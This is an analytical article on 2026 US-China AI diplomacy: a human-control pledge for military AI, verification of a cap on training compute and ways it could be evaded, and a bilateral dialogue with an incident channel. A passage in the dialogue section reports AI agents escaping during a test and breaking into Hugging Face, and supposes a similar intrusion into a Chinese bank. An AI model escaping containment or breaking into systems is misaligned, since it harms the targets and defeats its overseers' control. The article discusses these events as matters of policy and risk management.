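Trump and Xi discussed a much broader commitment in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks included the commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says that AI should stay under human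 control but mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Beijing could therefore deny having made the promise Bessent described.

Even a government that meant to honor the agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI wouldn't know exactly what it requires. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. US policy allows either reading. The NSCAI endorsed the Pentagon's position that human judgment must be involved in decisions to take life, but added that the kind of involvement depends on the weapon and the time available. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

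Breaking this commitment could also help a country win battles. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. Hegseth's strategy has the same aim. The commitment is more believable for the decision to start a war, because political leaders usually want to make that decision themselves.

### A limit on large training runs

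Calls to slow AI development grew in 2026, including the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Democracies could slow down by more than their lead over China if an agreement also limited Chinese developers and each government could verify the other's compliance.

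The amount of computation used to train a single model is the easiest thing to limit. Suppose the two governments set the limit at 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. Assume that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A developer could reach the limit with a short run on many chips or a long run on few.

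| Length of the run | Chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 135 megawatts |
| 100 days | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 500 days | 5,800 | 8 megawatts |

A site that uses 135 megawatts needs large power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can see. A site that uses eight megawatts is easy to hide among ordinary factories, but a run there takes more than 16 months, which gives spies, informers and customs officers much longer to find it. Splitting the work between several small sites would save time, but more people would know about it.

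In satellite images, however, a data center training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need evidence from inside. In one possible scheme, each chip regularly records a short digital fingerprint of the model it is working on. The developer later gives inspectors a full record of the training run, and they repeat a few randomly chosen parts to check that the results match the fingerprints. A developer that had trained a larger model than it admitted would have to explain the missing computing time.

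Inspections would work only for chips that the inspectors know about and whose records nobody can alter. Sales records could help trace Nvidia chips, but smuggled chips and those Huawei makes in China would be harder to count. Each government would also worry about inspectors stealing its companies' methods, so much of the checking would have to be done on secure machines that reveal only whether the developer kept to the limit.

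The two governments would also have to keep lowering any limit on computation, because developers need less computation to build an equally capable model as training methods improve. They would need a rule for additional training of finished models too, or a developer could exceed the limit by training the same model in several runs that each stay under it.

China could benefit from a limit on training computation without cheating. xAI used about 30 times as much computation for Grok 4 as Alibaba did for Qwen3-Max, so a limit at a tenth of Grok 4's level would have prohibited xAI's run while letting Alibaba triple the size of its own. This is a stronger argument than the skeptics' usual complaint that restraint would bind only one side. Negotiators could instead let each country increase its largest run by the same percentage every year, which would preserve the American advantage but give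 China much less reason to sign.

Nobody can verify a promise about nuclear launch, but neither country would gain much by secretly breaking it. Secretly breaking a limit on training runs might give a country the advantage that both fear, although governments could verify a good deal about those runs. The limit would also need inspections and an accurate count of chips before it took effect, and preparing those could easily take years.

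### The US-China dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials have started with something much smaller, a government dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi agreed to establish when Trump visited China in May 2026. The agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Earlier talks in Geneva in May 2024 produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

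*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials believe talks would show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable, even if the two sides reached no agreement. Someone who expects Beijing to break every promise could therefore still support the talks.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favor limited talks in which the two countries would exchange technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. Export controls and open-source policy would stay off the agenda. Neither side would have to trust the other, because an American engineer who learns a better way to test a model can try it herself. But the exchange would not ease the pressure to release models before competitors do, so a company that learned of a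 flaw this way would have no more time to fix it.

The documents also propose that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts. That may be hard to arrange, because neither government has a single institution with both the ability to test models and authority over national security, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The first round of dialogue on AI took place in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to the Chinese state media report *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, both economic officials, led it. Because the dialogue was part of trade negotiations, a negotiator might trade a safety measure for a lower tariff or easier access to chips.

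On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council announced the same arrangements but called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, although the White House had said that the leaders agreed on Trump's term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) includes both texts. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the difference in wording matters little in practice, but it is a reason to be careful with any commitment that only one government has described.

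The incident channel could be useful without any verification. Suppose an American company's agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Beijing might mistake this for an attack, and Washington would have good reason to explain quickly that it was an accident. But a warning after an escape can only limit the damage, and it depends on the company noticing the escape and telling its government. Bessent has said that later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

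The day after the announcement, Trump still rejected a slower pace, saying the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

In a November speech, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. American officials would be recommending tests that their own government doesn't require, but they might still persuade Chinese developers to test for the hacking and biology risks that China's mainly political checks don't clearly cover.

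Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury Department, which Bessent heads, and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The timing fits Chen's prediction that Washington's strategy of containing China would become more obvious after the midterm elections. But the talks continued. In Shenzhen three days after the rule came out, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

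Back in Washington, Trump said of super intelligence that "it may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said in the same briefing that "whoever wins SI wins". These views are compatible as long as the guardrails cover accidents and don't delay American models. Bessent reasons similarly. He told CNBC that the military understanding would not affect the competition, and that keeping the American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

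A bilateral deal also suits the administration better than a global one. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and the Action Plan expresses distrust of international bodies. Beijing, however, wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. The bilateral talks let both governments avoid that dispute for now, though any shared rules would eventually have to cover companies in other countries.

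The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether they met that day or agreed on anything.
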